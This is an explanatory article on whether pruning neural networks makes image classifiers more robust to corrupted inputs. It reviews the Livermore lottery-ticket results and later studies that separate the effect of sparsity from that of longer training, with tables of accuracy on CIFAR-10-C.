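Here $w_{a,c}$ is the share of test images that have corruption $c$ and go to a network trained with augmentation $a$. $T_a$ is that network's robustness on its training images. $G_a$ is the difference between $T_a$ and the network's robustness on new images with the same augmentation. $S_{a,c}$ is the further difference when corruption $c$ replaces the augmentation. Subtracting $G_a$ and $S_{a,c}$ in full gives the worst case.

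The theorem puts an upper limit on $S_{a,c}$ that depends on the distance between the augmented images and the corrupted ones. For each class, this distance is the smallest average change that would turn one set of images into the other. A gate that sends images to the network whose training data is closest to them therefore reduces the loss the shift can cause.

The limit is meant to hold for any classifier the deck uses. It does if robustness means the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the network misclassifies, because moving an image by some distance changes this margin by at most the same distance. The limit can't hold for every classifier if robustness means accuracy, because a network can classify every augmented image correctly and still fail after a tiny change if the images lie close to the boundary between two classes. A larger average margin also doesn't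 guarantee a higher share of correct answers.

A higher lower limit also doesn't show that the adaptive deck is more robust. Suppose the theory guarantees a robustness of at least 60 for an adaptive deck and at least 50 for a simple one. The actual values could still be 62 for the adaptive deck and 70 for the simple one. Choosing the network with the closest training data might also reduce the loss from the shift but select a network with a lower $T_a$ or a larger $G_a$. To prove the adaptive deck is more robust, the group would need to show that the adaptive deck's lower limit exceeds an upper limit for the simple deck.

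The formula also assumes that one network classifies each image, which makes the deck's robustness a weighted average of its members' robustness. If the deck averages its members' predictions instead, a confident correct prediction can outweigh a less confident wrong one. The simple six-network ResNet-18 deck at 95% sparsity reached 91.9% accuracy on corrupted images, while single networks of the two kinds in it scored about 90% and 86%.

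## What causes the gain and where it holds

Learning-rate rewinding, the method used to produce the record-setting decks, removes weights from a network but also trains it for much longer than the dense baseline. Either change could explain the higher corruption accuracy. If longer training is the cause, a dense network trained for as long would be just as robust, and the benefit of pruning would be the memory it saves.

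### Sparsity or longer training

*A Winning Hand* gives a formula for the total length of training with rewinding. If a normal run takes $T$ epochs and each of $n$ pruning rounds returns to epoch $r$, the total is

$$(n+1)T - nr.$$

For ResNet-18, $T$ is 160 and $r$ is about 12, so 13 rounds take 2,084 epochs. The dense baseline trained for 160.

The Livermore group tested whether this mattered by turning fine-tuning into learning-rate rewinding one step at a time, always at 95% sparsity. With a longer period of fine-tuning at a low learning rate, ResNet-18 reached 70.9% corruption accuracy. Restarting the learning-rate schedule for that period raised this to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. The dense network scored 73.7%, so only the versions with several rounds beat it.

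The table below combines this test with the group's main results for ResNet-18. The numbers of epochs follow from the formula.

| Pruning rounds | Final sparsity | Total epochs | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 0% | 160 | 73.7% |
| 1 | 95% | 308 | 72.6% |
| 4 | 95% | 752 | at least 75% |
| 7 | 79% | 1,196 | 75.7% |
| 10 | 89% | 1,640 | 76.1% |
| 13 | 95% | 2,084 | 75.6% |

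The group concluded that several rounds of pruning are needed and that longer retraining alone is not enough. But each extra round also adds 148 epochs of training and another restart of the learning rate. Going from one round to four more than doubles the training, so the test can't show whether the network benefits from gentler pruning or from the extra training. The test lacked two networks that would separate these explanations: a dense one trained for 752 epochs with the same restarts, and one pruned in a single round and then retrained until its total also reached 752 epochs.

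The table shows that most of the gain comes early. Going from four rounds to 13 makes training almost three times as long but barely changes corruption accuracy. The group suggested that fewer rounds than usual might be enough.

### What happens when dense networks train for longer

Jin, Carbin and colleagues made the missing comparison with dense networks, but on ordinary images, in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022). They trained dense networks for as many steps as learning-rate rewinding takes, with the same restarts, but without removing any weights. Frankle and Carbin, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, both co-wrote the paper.

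On ordinary training data, the dense networks did as well as the pruned ones or better. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.4% on ImageNet, dense or pruned. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 29.0% for the long-trained dense ResNet-32 and 29.9% for the best network from learning-rate rewinding. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the two procedures gave indistinguishable results until fewer than about 1% of the weights remained. Longer training therefore probably caused the 0.6-point gain in clean accuracy that Livermore found for ResNet-18.

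The result changed when Jin and colleagues gave some training images random wrong labels. Pruned networks then beat long-trained dense ones in nine of 13 tests. The difference was largest for VGG-16, where the dense networks' error rates were 3.6 to 34.2 percentage points higher, depending on the share of wrong labels. A dense network has enough weights to memorize the wrong labels, while a pruned one fits them much less closely. Dense networks with fewer filters per layer showed a similar benefit, so the benefit seems to come from having fewer weights, regardless of how their number is reduced.

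Removing weights can therefore help in a way that longer training can't, but it is less clear that this explains Livermore's results. Jin and colleagues trained on data with wrong labels and tested on uncorrupted images, whereas Livermore tested on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. The methods also ranked differently. Weight rewinding worked better with wrong labels than learning-rate rewinding did, but learning-rate rewinding was usually more robust to corrupted images in Livermore's tests. If protection against memorizing were the main cause of both effects, the same method should lead in both.

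Training time is a much weaker explanation for initialization tickets, because edgepopup and biprop ran for only about one and a half times as long as the dense baseline and never trained the weights. These networks' robustness to noise probably has a different cause from the rewound networks' improvement on blurred images.

### Other differences in training

The training recipes for the dense and pruned networks differed in more than length. The dense Conv networks, the small VGG-type models in Livermore's comparison, trained for 100 epochs in batches of 60 images. They used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). The pruned versions used stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer, with weight decay and batches of 128. The group took the dense recipe from the original lottery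 ticket paper and, for the pruned networks, used settings tuned for each pruning method.

The difference in training settings matters most for the Fourier heat maps of Conv8, where initialization tickets far outperformed the dense network. Part of that gap could come from the optimizer or the weight decay. The newer settings can't explain all of it, because fine-tuning and gradual pruning used similar settings and made Conv8 worse at many frequencies. Still, a dense Conv8 trained with the pruned networks' settings would be a fairer baseline.

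For the larger networks, the recipes were closer, and one difference favored the dense network. The dense ResNet-18 used a variant called PreAct ResNet-18, which the group chose because it was more accurate and more robust, while the rewound networks used the standard design. The rewound networks' advantage of about two points may therefore understate the effect of rewinding.

The learning rate is another possible cause. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that training with large learning rates made networks both easier to prune and more robust. Learning-rate rewinding returns to a large learning rate in every round, and in Livermore's test restarting the schedule added 1.7 points without lengthening training. Large learning rates could both improve robustness and allow most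 of the weights to be removed without harm, in which case sparsity would accompany robustness without causing it.

However, Barsbey and colleagues studied a different kind of robustness, to spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not in use. For example, a network that has mostly seen camels in deserts may label a cow on sand as a camel. One of their datasets does contain corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but the type of corruption goes with the class in 90% of the training images, and the network has to learn to ignore it. CIFAR-10-C is difficult because the network has usually never seen the corruption. Their work makes the learning rate a plausible common cause, but a direct test would vary it in dense networks and measure accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

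*A Winning Hand* lists as open questions why only some pruning methods work and why compression can improve robustness beyond what clean accuracy would predict.

### Which shifts pruning helps with

Networks that are more accurate on clean images are usually more accurate on altered ones too. To find out whether a method adds any robustness of its own, researchers therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy under distribution shift beyond what a network's clean accuracy predicts:

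$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shift}} - \beta(A_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $A_{\text{shift}}$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ are the network's accuracies on shifted and clean images, and $\beta$ is the trend relating the two across many ordinary networks. If networks with 94% clean accuracy typically score 72% on corrupted images, a network with the same clean accuracy that scores 76% has an effective robustness of 4 percentage points.

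Of Livermore's two successful approaches, learning-rate rewinding raised ResNet-18's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so some of its gain on corrupted images may follow from the gain on clean ones. The other, edgepopup, gained accuracy on corrupted images at 80% sparsity but lost accuracy on clean ones, so a trend of the two accuracies rising together can't explain its gain.

A follow-up paper, *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022), examined where such gains occur. Four of its five authors worked at Livermore, including Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura from the original paper. The team pruned Conv8, ResNet-18 and VGG16 with the same six methods and tested the pruned networks on each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. They also used CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure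 as closely as possible.

They sorted these shifts by the spatial frequencies that each one changes most:

- **Low frequencies:** brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow and the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1.
- **Middle frequencies:** the four kinds of blur, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.
- **High frequencies:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

For low-frequency shifts, clean accuracy often predicted accuracy under the shift well, regardless of the pruning method. This relationship did not hold for several shifts at middle and high frequencies, including pixelation and noise. Initialization tickets gained robustness at high frequencies, where networks with lower clean accuracy could even do better on noisy images.

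This fits the results for individual corruptions in *A Winning Hand*, where most of edgepopup's gain came from noise. It also limits how far those results apply to ordinary use. CIFAR-10.1 is the only shift in the CIFAR-10 experiments that comes from new photographs instead of artificial changes, and it is one of the shifts where pruning seldom adds much beyond its effect on clean accuracy. An engineer who expects sensor noise has a better reason to try initialization tickets than one who expects fog or a new set of photographs.

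Fridovich-Keil and colleagues then looked for a property of the networks that could explain the differences. One candidate was the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to tiny changes in the image. It was rarely a good predictor, but rewound networks with lower norms tended to be more accurate under middle-frequency corruptions, which is at least consistent with rewound networks' improvement on blurred images.

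They also designed a test based on the waves that make up an image. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which gives its position. The phases carry most of the information about edges and shapes. The test gradually replaces one image's amplitudes with another's while keeping the first image's phases, so a person can still recognize the object. A robust network should keep giving the same answer. The test strongly predicted robustness for versions of CLIP, a large model trained on a huge and varied collection of images. For pruned networks, it worked in some cases but explained little of the behaviour under high-frequency noise, where initialization tickets gained most. No single measure explained robustness across all the models and shifts.

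### Whether other researchers find the gain

Results from outside Livermore are mixed. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) identifies *Can You Win Everything with A Lottery Ticket?* (2022), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, as the closest earlier study. Kim reports that in this study, lottery tickets at suitable sparsity levels matched or outperformed dense networks under distribution shift, although performance on certain shifts was more sensitive to pruning. This broadly supports the Livermore group's claim and its warning that the level of sparsity matters.

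Kim, at the University of Tokyo, asked whether a sparse network can replace a dense one already in use. For the main experiment, Kim trained a dense network for 200 epochs, removed the smallest weights in a single step, reset the rest to their initial random values and trained this sparse network, or "ticket", for another 200 epochs. The table lists the accuracy of the dense network and then that of the ticket, in per cent.

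| Network and data | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 94.62 / 94.63 | 65.71 / 65.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 94.62 / 94.46 | 65.71 / 64.14 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 94.62 / 94.13 | 65.71 / 62.94 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 94.62 / 93.38 | 65.71 / 61.52 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 94.86 / 94.79 | 67.75 / 68.29 |
| WideResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 94.18 / 93.01 | 65.21 / 61.67 |
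| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 75.30 / 74.66 | 43.50 / 42.10 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 75.30 / 73.75 | 43.50 / 40.06 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ticket was about as robust as the dense network at 50% sparsity but lost more than four points at 95%, where Livermore's rewound networks gained about two. The scores aren't comparable with Livermore's, because these CIFAR-10 tests used only four of the 15 corruptions (Gaussian noise, shot noise, brightness and contrast) and the CIFAR-100 tests used only Gaussian noise. The narrower test doesn't explain the losses, because ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity also scored below the dense network in a separate experiment with all 15 corruptions (71.27% against 72.42%).

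The pruning method is a more likely reason for the difference. Kim's tickets went through one round of pruning and lost everything the weights had learned, unlike networks pruned with learning-rate rewinding. Livermore found that a single round wasn't enough. The comparison with all 15 corruptions included a version with two rounds, which scored 71.40%, but each round had only 20 epochs of fine-tuning. Livermore used seven rounds of about 150 epochs to reach similar sparsity. Kim's study therefore doesn't replicate Livermore's best method, and the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

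Kim's design still helps identify the cause, because the final ticket and the dense network each trained for 200 epochs. With equal training time, sparsity did not clearly improve ResNet-18's robustness, and higher levels of sparsity reduced it. Together with Jin and colleagues' results on clean images, this makes it likely that much of the gain from rewinding comes from longer training. This isn't proof, because pruning gently over several rounds might also select better weights to keep.

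The results for other networks fit the Livermore group's condition that the starting network must have enough surplus weights. WideResNet-28-2 has 1.47 million weights, compared with 11.17 million for ResNet-18, and it lost 3.5 points of corruption accuracy at 80% sparsity. ResNet-34, which is deeper than ResNet-18, gained half a point. The losses were also larger on CIFAR-100 at 50% sparsity than on CIFAR-10, as expected if the harder task leaves fewer surplus weights.

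Kim also found that a pruned network can change a system's decisions even when its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a system accepts confident predictions and sends the least confident tenth to a person for review. When Kim replaced the dense ResNet-18 with a ticket at 80% sparsity and kept the same confidence threshold, about 8.5% of test images moved between the accepted and reviewed groups. Retraining probably accounts for much of this, since a network that kept its trained weights and was only gently fine-tuned changed 3.7% of the decisions in a related experiment at the same sparsity. Such changes aren't necessarily harmful, but an organization doing the "high regret" work that Livermore describes would need to check them before replacing a model.

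### Beyond image classifiers

These experiments provide little evidence about language models, which have far more weights and face different kinds of shift. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026), by Tong and colleagues, benchmarks quantized and sparse language models. Kim cites it among studies showing that overall accuracy can hide other changes in a compressed model. Tong and colleagues recalibrated each compressed model to restore its coverage, meaning how often the set of answers it considers plausible contains the correct one. Their work concerns whether a compressed model's uncertainty is reliable, not whether pruning makes it more accurate on unfamiliar inputs.
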